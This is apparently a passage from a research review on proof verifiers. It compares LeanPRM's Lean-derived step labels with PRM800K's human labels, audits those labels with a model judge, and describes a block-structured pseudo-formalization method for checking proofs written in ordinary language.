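Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues wanted Lean labels for proofs in ordinary language. Translating finished proofs was unattractive because the Lean and ordinary-language versions rarely match well. Lu, Wan and colleagues, who had already trained a verifier on Lean's step-level feedback, tried translating Lean into prose in *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024), but experts accepted only 72% of 60 sampled translations. In LeanPRM, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues instead have a model write both versions at once.

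The researchers started with about 17,800 theorems that public collections had already stated formally in Lean. This removed one source of mistranslation, provided those statements were correct. For each theorem, a model (usually Claude Sonnet 5) wrote a numbered proof in one pass. Each step had a sentence of ordinary mathematics and the Lean tactic that carries it out.

The model got no feedback from Lean while writing, because it would have used the feedback to repair mistakes that the researchers wanted to keep. The researchers also never asked it to make errors, so its mistakes are natural, unlike those planted in PRMBench.

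Lean then checked each proof. If every proof passed, a second model call confirmed that the prose matched the formal proof, and every step got the label "correct". Otherwise, the steps before the first failure got the label "correct", and the failing step and all later ones got the label "incorrect".

One of the theorems is that for every exponent k of at least 2 and every bound N, some number n larger than N divides the sum of the k-th powers of its divisors. The model's proof used n = 1, which can't be larger than every bound. Lean stopped at the fourth step, an attempt to show that 1 is greater than N, so the first three steps are correct and the last two are incorrect.

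A step can fail the check even when its mathematics is correct. Another proof used the true fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but its Lean line cited the corresponding theorem in a form that the installed library didn't accept. For each failure, the second model call could repair a pure syntax error once, assign the failure to one of ten error classes, or discard the proof. Four of the classes cover formal problems, such as misapplying a library theorem, and six cover mathematical ones, such as a missing case. The researchers dropped every proof whose first failure was in a formal class.

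This left 10,634 proofs with 152,005 step labels, none of them made by humans. 6,370 proofs are correct throughout and 4,264 contain an error. Some loopholes remained, and a text search found one proof in the training set that was labelled correct although it contained "sorry".

The method depends on a capable model to write the formal code. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) tried a similar method with 7-billion-parameter models, which wrote brittle Lean code that didn't match their own prose.

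### Lean's labels against human labels

The researchers trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, in the same way, one on LeanPRM and the other on the human labels in PRM800K. The finished verifiers read only prose. For a proof with both correct and incorrect steps, the training reward was:

reward = 0.7 × acceptance rate × catch rate + 0.3 if the verdict on the whole proof is right

Because the two rates are multiplied, the first term is zero for a verifier that accepts every step or rejects every step. StepWiser began accepting too many steps when most of its training labels were positive, and this term helps prevent that.

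| Test and measure | Before training | Human labels (PRM800K) | Lean labels (LeanPRM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench, proofs with every step labelled correctly | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify, whole solutions (balanced accuracy) | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench, whole proofs (balanced accuracy) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench, first errors located | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench, first error (balanced F1) | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

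The Lean-trained verifier won on four of the five tests. The result on LeanPRM-Bench is weak evidence because its proofs and labels come from the same process as the training data. The results on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are more convincing because people labelled those solutions and other models wrote most or all of them.

Both verifiers trained on 32,000 examples, which meant about three passes through LeanPRM but less than half of PRM800K. The scores of the verifier trained on human labels had mostly levelled off by then, so more training on those labels might not have helped much.

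In a practical test, each verifier chose one of 16 proofs of an olympiad problem. The Lean-trained verifier did slightly better, picking a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the human-trained one and 32.4% for a random choice. The human-trained verifier accepted about 79% of the proofs, though only 30% were correct, so human labels on easier problems can also produce a lenient verifier.

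Training on LeanPRM hardly helped on ProcessBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think the main reason is a difference in labelling rules. LeanPRM marks any unjustified step as an error, while ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the solution's validity. A verifier trained on the stricter rule should therefore place errors too early on ProcessBench. In a longer training run, the number of errors placed too early rose from 158 to 236 to 379 at three successive points, but the training data also changed during the run.

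The researchers say they haven't tested this explanation directly, and other explanations are possible. PRM800K and part of ProcessBench use similar problems, which favours the human-trained verifier. A verifier would also place errors too early if its training data contained sound steps labelled "incorrect", and LeanPRM has many such steps.

### Where judges come back in

Lean finds the first formal step that fails, but a model classifies the failure as mathematical or not. To check the results, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 read samples of the proofs with the labels hidden.

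The researchers took a first sample of proofs before they dropped the formal error classes. In that sample, Opus 5 disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but it found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. A second check covered 30 failing steps from each of several classes. In the four formal classes, Opus 5 judged 23 to 28 of the 30 steps to be sound, so the researchers dropped those classes. In the two largest mathematical classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, it judged 13 of 30 to be sound, as mentioned earlier. Those two classes stayed in the data, and the check didn't cover the other four mathematical classes.

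With only 30 steps per class, the true share of steps that Opus 5 would call sound could be anywhere from about 27% to 61%. A failing step also causes every later step to be labelled "incorrect".

LeanPRM's "correct" labels seem reliable, but many of its "incorrect" labels don't. A lenient judge such as GPT-4.1 shows the opposite pattern, since its rejections were much more trustworthy than its approvals. One could keep an "incorrect" label only when a judge also finds an error at that step. This would remove many bad labels, but it would also remove the labels on real errors that the judge misses, which are the most useful for training a better verifier.

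A weakness of the audit is that Claude models wrote the proofs and a Claude model checked the labels, so they may miss the same errors. A few hundred human labels would show whether the 13 "sound" steps are sound.

The comparison with PRM800K also can't show how much of the improvement came from Lean's labels, because the two datasets contain different kinds of text. LeanPRM contains proofs, which Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench also test, while PRM800K contains worked solutions with short answers. A good part of the gain could therefore come from training on proofs. The researchers didn't train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a judge, which would help separate the two effects.

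### A halfway method

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) keeps the proof in ordinary language but gives it the structure of a formal one. A model rewrites the proof as separate blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. Each block also names the blocks it relies on, and these links can't be circular. The model then checks one block at a time, assuming that the blocks it relies on are correct. A final model call combines the objections into a verdict and can ignore trivial ones, such as typos.

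This resembles Mukherjee and colleagues' method of showing a judge only a step's premises. Shorter blocks make it easier to notice when an argument assumes more than an earlier result established. In a solution to an olympiad problem, one block showed that a set can't contain both a number d and its negative. A later block treated this as if it meant that every nonzero number in the set had the same sign, and the check flagged the unsupported inference.

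The researchers compared the method with an ordinary judge prompt on the same models. On Hard2Verify, after eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, both caught about 90% of the wrong steps, but the block method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, the block method found more of the known errors than the ordinary judge, though both missed roughly 40% of them after eight runs.

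A third test used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, a single run of the block method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for the ordinary judge, a difference of only about three errors. About three-quarters of each method's objections were right. GPT-5.5 also labelled which objections matched the referees'.

Rewriting a proof can go wrong, just as translating it into Lean can. Naik and colleagues found that judges sometimes make up a missing argument and credit it to the solver, and a model could do the same when rewriting. Barkallah and colleagues therefore have the model compare the two versions and fix any differences. Without this comparison, the results were worse but still better than the ordinary judge's. The method can work on mathematics that formal libraries don't cover, but its labels still come from a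 judge.

### What can be formalised at present

Formal labels are most practical for short logical deductions, school arithmetic and competition problems in algebra, inequalities and number theory. LeanPRM draws 98% of its proofs from two collections of mostly such problems, with some calculus and combinatorics. The results for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 suggest that models can now also formalise most textbook statements in algebra, analysis and topology, though whole proofs are harder. Programs are suitable if they have a full specification, and some legal rules are precise enough to translate into logic.

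Research mathematics is harder to formalise because the formal libraries lack many of its definitions. Barkallah and colleagues note that the work can take experts months or years, even with a lot of help from AI. In one project that Tan describes, a team of mathematicians needed a month just to state the key theorem in Lean. Formalisation can be much quicker when the definitions already exist. Tan reports that Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, proved several of Paul Erdős's long-open problems in Lean.

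Everyday reasoning often depends on unstated facts. One of Kim and colleagues' problems needs the rule that if someone won a prize at a place where an event was held, they won it at that event. GPT-5 translated the premises faithfully but couldn't reach the conclusion without this rule. Someone had to decide whether to add it, and Lean and Z3 can't check whether such an assumption is true in the real world.
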